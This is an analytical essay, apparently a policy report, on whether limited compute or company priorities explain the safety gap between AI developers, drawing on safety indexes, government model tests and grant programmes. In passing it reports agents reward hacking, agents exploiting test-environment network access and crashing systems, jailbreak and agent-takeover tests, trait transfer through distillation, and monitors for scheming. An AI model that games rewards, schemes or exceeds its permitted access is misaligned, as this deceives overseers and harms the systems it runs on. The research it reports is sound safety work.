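A company needs almost no compute to write a whistleblower policy or publish the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. If a lack of chips were the main reason for the safety gap, developers with little compute would do nearly as well as the leading labs on measures like these. The next table shows the average letter grade in each domain for two groups of developers. The first group is OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the second is Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

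| Domain | Leading labs | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Current harms | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | 1.2 | 0 |

The gap is widest in risk assessment, which fits the compute explanation because long tests of AI agents use many chips. But it is almost as wide in governance and information sharing, where chips hardly matter. It is much narrower in current harms, where grades depend partly on how well a company has trained its model to behave. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in that category, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. The gap in existential safety is also small, but only because the leading labs did badly too.

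Magic, Cohere and Naver are not leading labs, but all three are on METR's list of companies with published safety policies. A small company may lack the staff to write such a policy, as well as the chips for testing, but it can copy much from other developers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers and found that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every point would get 54%, three times the median score, which must therefore be about 18%. Some of those practices would commit a company to expensive tests, but many only require clearer rules about who decides what.

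The leading labs also skip tests that they could afford. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies ran a human trial that compared people with and without the help of its flagship model. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned one since GPT-5. A leading lab could fund many of these trials with a tiny fraction of its compute budget.

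### Changes since the previous edition

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, yet its grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions. Z.ai raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and its grade fell from D to D-. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse and three kept their grades.

These changes are weak evidence. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute had added two indicators, on incidents and military use, that may have lowered some scores. A company also needs time to buy chips and complete tests with them. Even so, a large increase in compute did not bring a quick improvement at OpenAI.

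The older results show the same broad division. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies and the next group, which then included xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It said recent steps by some companies in that group could help close the gap, but only Meta has since moved closer to the top three.

### How GLM-5.2 behaved in U.S. government tests

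The index relies heavily on what companies publish, but tests of the models can reveal safety work that a company never described. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with American ones and with two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

CAISI first measured what the models could do. To put 35 models on one scale, it gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that:

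probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI used for its charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success on a task by ten, raising a 50% chance to 91%. GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a benchmark that tests the ability to exploit software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

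The safeguard results were mixed.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most of them, even when testers used public jailbreaks |
| 10 longer tasks that involved developing exploits as an agent | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than U.S. models but less often than the other Chinese models |
| Public attacks that try to take control of an agent | None succeeded |
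| Attacks that an automated system adapted to each model | Held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed U.S. models |

Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards, agent security or cyber capabilities for GLM-5.2. Yet the model refused most malicious cyber requests and resisted every public attack of this kind, which suggests that Z.ai had done some safety training that its published results didn't reflect.

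Compute is also a poor explanation for the differences between the Chinese models. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all start-ups working under the same export controls, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other two companies' models. GLM-5.2 was newer than DeepSeek V4, so part of its advantage may come from a few more months of work. Z.ai also scored higher than DeepSeek for current harms in the index, with a C- compared with a D-, although the index covers an earlier GLM model.

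The gap between the Chinese and American models is harder to interpret. CAISI tested the American models with the same safeguards as the public versions, including any filters for dangerous subjects. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, as someone who downloaded the weights might. Filters could therefore account for some of the American models' advantage on biology questions.

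That part of the gap comes from publishing weights and would exist no matter how many chips a developer owned. Users can also remove a model's refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. To measure the effect of compute, testers would have to compare all the models without filters, then compare the companies' hosted services with any filters in place.

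### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, has also been testing models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks risks from cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Its first results, from 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, risk had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year. The Claude and GPT families consistently had the lowest risk.

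The low risk of Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families fits the compute explanation, since both companies are among the developers with the most chips. It also fits the view that they care more about safety. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, so national bias is unlikely to explain its favourable results for American models.

Later results show that more compute does not automatically lower risk. Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The leading labs' compute grew quickly during this period, but they used most of it to make models more capable, which can raise risk faster than safety work reduces it.

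The new version may also include harder tests or different calculations, so some of the severalfold rise could come from the change in method. The different trends for misuse and loss of control are more informative, because a general shortage of chips would hold back both kinds of safety work, whereas a company that cares most about misuse could improve its safeguards there and neglect other risks.

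### Priorities

Management priorities explain xAI's grade better than compute does. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. xAI tested Grok 4.1 for some dangerous capabilities, but not for its ability to automate AI research, and it had no procedure linking a worrying result to a decision about release. It also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the safety index began, although answering the few dozen questions takes some staff time and no compute.

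Glass.ai's staff count also suggests that priorities matter. Anthropic had nearly a third of the safety staff at the four labs, and it has the highest score in the index despite having about a third less compute than OpenAI.

The reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplayed severe risks, but the company also has little compute, so either could explain its last place. Meta's example suggests that priorities can change quickly. After its leadership changed, the company published a more detailed safety framework and ran more tests, and the reviewers noticed that it was taking severe risks more seriously.

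Despite having plentiful compute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Pressure from rivals has grown along with these companies' compute.

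The index came out before OpenAI restricted Astra in August and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Both decisions would probably count in the companies' favour. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 also came too late for this edition.

A company with few chips has to give up more of its research to run the same safety tests, so it needs a stronger commitment to safety to choose to run them. A manager who would gladly spend 0.5% of the research budget on a testing programme at OpenAI might refuse to spend the 12% that the same programme would need at Z.ai. The same level of concern about safety could therefore lead to a full set of tests at OpenAI and none at Z.ai.

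### Law and reporting customs

Differences in law could produce the same pattern as differences in compute. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so American companies may publish dangerous-capability tests because they have to. But the law can't be the only reason, because xAI published its results for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, before the law took effect in January 2026, and the leading labs had been publishing such tests for longer.

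Chinese companies have different incentives. The summary of Chinese law that the institute gave to the reviewers describes fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover for breaking binding rules, and regulators can also suspend a service. When the institute collected its evidence, no binding national rule or standard explicitly covered severe risks from advanced AI. A company that wants to avoid punishment will therefore focus on the content tests.

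The institute also warns against treating voluntary promises as the normal way to show concern for safety. Such promises are common in the United States, but Chinese companies often respond to draft laws and official guidance before these become binding. A Chinese company may follow a recommended standard closely without publishing anything about it.

In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville describes how rules can reduce disclosure even after a company has done the work. Z.ai set up a public record of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said it listed only those already public. It later removed the record from its website and announced that future findings would appear in state databases. China regulates how companies disclose such flaws, and Z.ai's supply of chips would not explain the change.

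China's 2025 rules on cyber incidents require companies to report serious cases to the authorities but not to the public. Colville points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily described their agents' break-ins. Disclosure therefore seems to depend on custom as well as law. Chinese labs do admit some failures, but in technical papers rather than system cards. These papers describe agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed and sometimes crashing internal systems.

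Strict AI laws do not guarantee a good grade. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the most demanding rules. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the EU began enforcing them, so the next edition will be a fairer test of their effect.

### What researchers choose to work on

Researchers also influence which experiments get chips. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese developers treat safety mainly as compliance. In such a lab, few people would ask for chips to study deception or interpretability, so extra compute would go to the projects that researchers already wanted to do.

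Chinese researchers do study some safety problems, especially those that also make products worse. One is reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to get a high score instead of doing its task properly. Colville cites a June paper from Alibaba's Qwen team on how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when a model is trained for long enough towards an imperfect goal. A coding agent that cheats on its tests is less useful to customers, so this research helps sales as well as safety.

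Interest in safety may be growing at ByteDance and DeepSeek. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents and a new safety department at ByteDance. Neither development shows how much compute the companies will provide for safety work, and a new department can struggle to get chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

### Objections to the index and the U.S. tests

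The index rewards companies for publishing. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it cannot verify what companies claim. Two of the 37 indicators also reflect the institute's own activities and outlook. One gives credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

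Leaving out the two most vulnerable domains, governance and information sharing, and averaging the letter grades for the other four produces the same ranking, except that Z.ai and Alibaba tie. Using only current harms changes the ranking more. Z.ai and Alibaba move ahead of Meta, and the rank correlation with compute falls from 0.77 to about 0.64. The focus on publication therefore probably makes some Chinese developers look worse than they are, but it does not create the leading labs' advantage.

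A Western bias would not explain every failing grade either, since xAI is American and Mistral is French. The panel included Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, and the reviewers received a summary of Chinese law for each domain. Some bias remains, however, because the index has an indicator for public whistleblower policies, which are unusual among Chinese companies, but none for private cooperation with a regulator.

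The objection to CAISI is that it belongs to the U.S. government, which competes with China in AI and restricts China's access to chips. It also keeps some of its tests private, including those for safeguards, so outsiders cannot repeat them. CAISI did take steps to be fair to Z.ai. It used the company's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results. It also used Z.ai's preferred instructions for mathematics questions, and the model's scores on those questions would have been 5–10% lower without them.

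Several of the results were favourable to GLM-5.2, including its resistance to public attacks on agents. The British AI Security Institute's tests of the model's cyber abilities also gave similar results. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Britain is an American ally, and it does not cover the safeguards. A Chinese laboratory could check the safeguards by running its own tests on the same published weights.

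### How much nine companies can show

If compute and safety scores were unrelated, the two rankings of the six developers would still agree at least this closely in 37 of the 720 possible orders, or about 5% of the time. Leaving out Z.ai, whose compute figure is the roughest, raises that to 12%. Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta also overlap, so the true order of these four developers could be different.

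A larger sample would help less than one might expect, because the developers with the most compute are also American, earn more, employ more safety researchers and keep their best models closed, and any of these traits could explain the differences in safety. A statistical comparison can separate the effect of compute from the others only if it includes companies that combine these traits differently, and there are few of them. xAI has ample compute and a poor safety record, which suggests that compute is not enough. No developer in the index has little compute and a good safety record, so the index cannot show whether a developer could do well without much compute.

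Following one company over time would avoid some of this difficulty. Z.ai is a good candidate because its access to money has changed much faster than its country's laws. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. If a lack of compute was the main obstacle to publishing dangerous-capability tests, Z.ai should begin publishing them once it has bought more chips. If it trains much larger models and still publishes none, the main obstacle was probably something else.

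## What less-resourced developers can borrow from others

A developer that cannot buy more chips can still get some help with safety from others. It can use published research, download tests and filters, let outside organisations test its models, or apply for a compute grant. It still has to train each new model to behave safely and check the result, because a good score for one model does not guarantee one for the next.

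### Tests, tools and filters

Sharing a test saves the most when it costs a lot to develop and little to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes one such case, the Virology Capabilities Test. The biosecurity group SecureBio created it to find out whether AI models could help people do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. The forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the work through its grant fund.

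Suppose a test of this kind has 300 questions, and a specialist paid $150 an hour spends ten hours writing and checking each one. The questions cost $450,000 to produce. A developer that borrows them and has its model answer each one ten times, at 5,000 tokens per answer, generates 15 million tokens. At the price Z.ai charged for GLM-5's output, those tokens would cost $48.

A developer can train its model on shared test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means little. Test writers can prevent this by keeping the questions private, but then a small developer has to ask them to run the test. A written test also can't replace a trial with people in a laboratory, which every developer would have to pay for separately.

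Tests of AI agents are harder to borrow cheaply, because each developer still has to run its own model through the tasks. Britain's AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, which saves a developer months of programming, but 3,000 three-day runs would still cost about $864,000 at the prices Chen and colleagues paid.

Some shared tools cost much less to use. Researchers on a fellowship programme at Anthropic helped develop Petri, in which one AI model tests another in conversation and a third grades the tested model's behaviour. Running 1,000 conversations of 50,000 tokens each would cost under $500 if all three models cost as much per token as GLM-5. The true cost would be higher because the models reprocess each conversation as it grows.

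The same programme produced free software that traces some of the steps a model takes internally to reach an answer. This spares other developers the work of inventing the method, but the software works only on supported models. A developer with a different model would first have to train extra components that imitate that model's inner workings.

Research findings are free to reuse, and some apply directly to smaller developers' work. Anthropic's fellows found that a model can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. When a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after careful filtering, but only when both models started from the same base model. A developer therefore has to watch for this when it distils its own earlier models, but less so when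 it distils a rival's unrelated model.

Open-weight filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, save a developer the cost of training its own. Running a filter still takes compute, and the amount grows with usage. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a filter with 8 billion parameters adds about 20% to the compute of a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token. That is close to the 23% overhead of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. A filter with 1 billion parameters would add only 2.5%, but it would probably miss more harmful content. Attackers can also download a public filter and practise against it until they find inputs that get past it.

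China's content tests show how a market can spread a fixed cost over many companies. ChinaTalk reports that a five-person start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba, and the question databases for these tests can have 20,000 to 70,000 entries. Vendors sell help with the process, some on the shopping site Taobao. A vendor can write the questions once and sell them to hundreds of customers. Few developers have to test for dangerous capabilities, so vendors have much less reason to offer help with those tests.

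Borrowing narrows the gap between developers without closing it. In the hypothetical $25 million testing programme, $5 million goes to compute and $20 million to everything else. If shared tools halved the $20 million, the programme would cost $15 million. Its share of the research budget would fall from 11.6% to 6.9% at Z.ai and from 0.5% to 0.3% at OpenAI.

### Testing by governments and independent groups

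A government institute or non-profit that tests a model with its own staff and money saves the developer even more. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models, according to its publication *The Alignment Project*. METR, Apollo Research and Concordia AI also test other organisations' models.

These testers do not evaluate every developer's models at the same stage. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the American and British institutes carry out evaluations through companies in their own countries. A cooperating company can let an institute test a model before release. The institutes have also tested Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, which they could do without the developer's help because the weights were public.

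Outside testers also have to choose which models to examine. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models, and most release several versions a year. A tester with limited staff will probably start with the strongest model, so the developer of the fifth-strongest cannot rely on getting a free evaluation.

Testing a model after its weights are released comes too late to change the copies people have already downloaded. If AISI finds a month after the release that people can use the model to learn how to attack a power grid, it can only warn grid operators and help the developer fix its next model.

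The developer could avoid this by giving testers access before it publishes the weights. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 left two weeks in which selected security partners could have done such work. But a Chinese company may be unwilling to give an unreleased model to an American or British government body, and China restricts how companies disclose software flaws.

Even in the United States, responsibility for testing is unclear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine federal bodies with some relevant expertise or authority and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. A June 2026 executive order began to set up classified tests of cyber abilities, but participation is voluntary for companies.

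### China's industry-wide tests

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, is the natural outside tester for Chinese developers. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, does not test models itself, but its members CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI do. Singer and colleagues found that the members test for risks ranging from content that harms China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

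CAICT began its safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. In February 2026 it released a second version that also covers severe risks from advanced models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the next round, in which companies could register models for tests in June and July. CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results.

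In an earlier round of these tests, published in July 2025, CAICT examined the coding abilities of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so a customer choosing between the three companies would learn little from them.

A developer can still use its own results privately. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive content. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping. A company short of chips has a commercial reason to fix such a fault, because every endless answer ties up chips it could use to serve customers.

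CAICT's rounds are less useful as a check before release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a round in June and July could at best have examined an unfinished version. Participation is also voluntary. DeepSeek was absent when Chinese companies renewed safety commitments first made through CAICT, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although CAICT has tested DeepSeek's models. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whose interview ChinAI summarises, said that China's rules do not require regular red-teaming of advanced models and mainly rely on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government.

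### Compute grants

Several programmes give researchers compute for safety work. Anthropic's fellows each get about $15,000 of compute a month for four months, enough to rent ten H100s continuously at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI runs a similar fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027. It promised fellows a stipend, compute support and credits for using its models, but not access to its internal systems, and did not announce an amount (OpenAI, 2026).

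The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* has raised more than $10 million since October 2023 from the forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists. In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million in grants for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Apollo Research is using its grant to build monitors that detect scheming from an agent's visible behaviour alone. Because these monitors do not depend on the internal design of one model, other developers could adopt them fairly easily.

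The Alignment Project, which AISI leads with other governments, companies and charities, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), and Amazon's cloud division offered £5 million in computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Capacity expected a second round later in 2026, but AISI now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

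The United States also has a public research cloud, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools government supercomputers with computing time donated by companies. It has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, according to NSF, the government science agency that runs it. Most of its grants are open to any field of research, although the first call for proposals emphasised safe and trustworthy AI. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that a new centre to operate the service will receive $35 million over five years. One donor, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 chips (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025).

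The table compares these sums with the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. It assumes $2 per chip-hour, $1.33 to the pound, and the current rate of support for 200 Anthropic fellows.

| Programme | Approximate value | Share of OpenAI's 2024 research compute | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fellowship, since early 2025 | $12 million in compute | 0.2% | Individual researchers and engineers |
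| OpenAI's fellowship | Not disclosed | Unknown | Individual researchers, engineers and practitioners |
| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | $10 million | 0.2% | Recent grantees are universities, non-profits and small firms |
| Alignment Project, first round | $36 million | 0.7% | Researchers in any discipline |
| Voltage Park's donation to NAIRR | $2 million in compute | 0.04% | Mainly U.S. academics, non-profits and public bodies |

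The known sums total $60 million. Even though they cover several years and include salaries, they equal 1.2% of one lab's spending on research compute in one year. They would be 28% of Z.ai's research budget.

None of these programmes is meant to help a rival developer test its models. NAIRR comes closest, because Granted lists some start-ups and small businesses among those eligible. Ai2 could qualify as an American non-profit, but Z.ai and Mistral could not, because the NAIRR Pilot call for proposals accepted only US-based researchers and educators. The fellowships support people who work on the sponsoring lab's priorities, and over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company. Small developers benefit mainly from what the recipients publish.

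### Whether chip controls help safety

Grants are so small that access to chips matters far more to Chinese developers. Supporters of U.S. export controls think the controls give the leading labs time for safety work, while critics point out that they leave Chinese developers with less compute for that work.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls. If Chinese labs are close behind, it says, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks stricter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A six-week delay like the one it announced in November would use up 6% to 12% of that lead, compared with an eighth to a quarter of the present one.

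Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour extending the American lead, to gain time to manage risks and to strengthen the U.S. position in negotiations. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* adds that this would leave fewer organisations in control of powerful AI, and compares the policy to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on nuclear power safety.

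The effect of the controls on the U.S. lead depends on what the United States would otherwise allow. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China the chips that Washington was then considering would cut the ratio to about two. That loss is far bigger than the 1–2% Alexander expected from safety laws.

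The argument for time is incomplete because the leading U.S. labs also race each other. Amodei himself said they are often a few months apart. If Anthropic fears losing customers to OpenAI, a two-year lead over Z.ai will not remove that fear. The controls could still make Congress more willing to regulate both companies, but only if fear of China is what now holds it back.

Some critics doubt that a large lead makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues of teams racing to build AI, in which each team can move faster by skimping on safety. When the teams don't know each other's progress, adding more teams raises the risk at low capability but lowers it at high capability. This result is about the number of teams, so it does not directly show what happens when one team gets further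 ahead. Ding also argues that tighter controls will undermine cooperation with China, including on using chips to verify agreements.

Ding writes that if AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the United States will have given up influence over China's chip supply. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues against abandoning safety oversight for the sake of a lead, because the risks would be permanent and the advantage temporary. A government could accept this argument against weakening safety rules and still keep the chip controls.

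Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs still want more high-end chips and lose engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones, which could leave fewer chips and less engineering time for safety tests. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, export controls have not stopped Chinese labs from building very competitive models, but may make it harder to run those models for many customers. If so, a company that gives customers priority would take chips away from voluntary safety tests.

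More chips would not necessarily restore those tests. If Z.ai's research budget doubled from $216 million to $432 million and its safety share stayed at an assumed 2%, its safety compute would rise by only $4.3 million. Even at a 4% share, it would spend $13 million more on safety and about $203 million more on everything else, mostly on making its models stronger. Whether the models became safer would depend on the added safety work keeping up with the danger from their greater capabilities.

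### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the share of its compute that a developer used for safety before and after its supply of compute changed. The freeze on Nvidia's H20 between April and July 2025 offers one chance to measure this. If export controls crowd out safety work, developers that relied on new H20s should have cut their safety tests more than developers that rented chips abroad. The $27 billion that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised in early 2026 offers another chance, since by the same reasoning those companies should now be running more safety tests.

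Both the share of compute used for safety and the total amount would matter, since a fast-growing developer can do more safety work even as that share falls. That pattern would support the critics' claim that more chips lead to more safety work, though a supporter of the chip controls could reply that capability work had grown even faster.

No developer has published these figures, and the indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI's compute at least tripled in 2025, but its grade in the AI Safety Index fell. Z.ai promised a large interpretability programme soon after raising money, which fits the critics' view, but it has not yet shown that it spent the money. ByteDance, which has far more resources than the Chinese start-ups, has set up a team for alignment and preparedness.

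Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety results by 2025. It also cites a U.S. government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. This evidence is consistent with both sides, because weak safeguards could be a reason to keep chips from a developer or a result of its lack of chips. But training a model to refuse such requests takes fairly little compute, so a difference that large is probably due more to priorities than to compute.

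Researchers could test the supporters' claim by checking whether leading labs use a longer lead to slow down. They could record how many weeks each lab spends testing a finished model, and compare this with its lead over Chinese and American rivals at the time. If testing periods lengthened when China fell behind, that would support Anthropic's argument. If they changed only when another U.S. lab released a model, chip controls would be the wrong way to give labs more time.

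Silicon Ranch suggests a compromise in which the United States stops selling chips to China but lets Chinese companies rent them in the cloud, where providers can watch for dangerous work. The November 2026 rule on remote access moved U.S. policy the other way. A narrower exception for safety tests would be hard to enforce, because a cloud provider can't easily tell a test of a model's hacking skills from an attempt to improve them.

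### The charge of commercial self-interest

Chip controls would also protect the business of the companies that call for them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI supports efforts in Congress to tighten the controls and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about Chinese open-weight models. These models are cheaper and, by one September estimate, only about four months behind.

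Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the publication that many of the companies' safety views are sincere. But he thinks they are commercially vulnerable because customers could switch to cheaper models, and he warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American labs were calling for a slower pace just as Chinese models undercut their prices, though she also thinks the labs have real safety concerns alongside commercial ones.

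One reply is that the main safety laws burden the largest companies most. Alexander points out that the duties to publish safety policies and test for mass-casualty risks fall on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that industry leaders often invoke the race with China to avoid regulation. The size thresholds in California and New York support his first point, since they exempt most smaller rivals.

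This reply works for testing rules but not for chip controls or limits on open weights, which mostly burden competitors. A lab that proposes testing rules for itself gives up some money and time, but a lab that asks Washington to restrict Z.ai's access to chips gives up only possible sales or cooperation in China. Proposals that mostly burden competitors therefore need stronger evidence from people with no stake in the outcome.

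A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a commercial motive. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, has no competing model to sell, and she told Tom's Hardware that the harm from models with their refusals removed outweighs their value to security researchers. Leading labs have also given away tools, such as Petri, that help their rivals as well as themselves.

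Von Thun would rather have public authorities set the standard, and cites the EU's AI Act as an example. Fist and colleagues propose that any new policy should neither disadvantage cautious labs nor create a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. Both approaches need experts who are independent of the labs. Ding warns that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's policy papers now work for the company or hope to.
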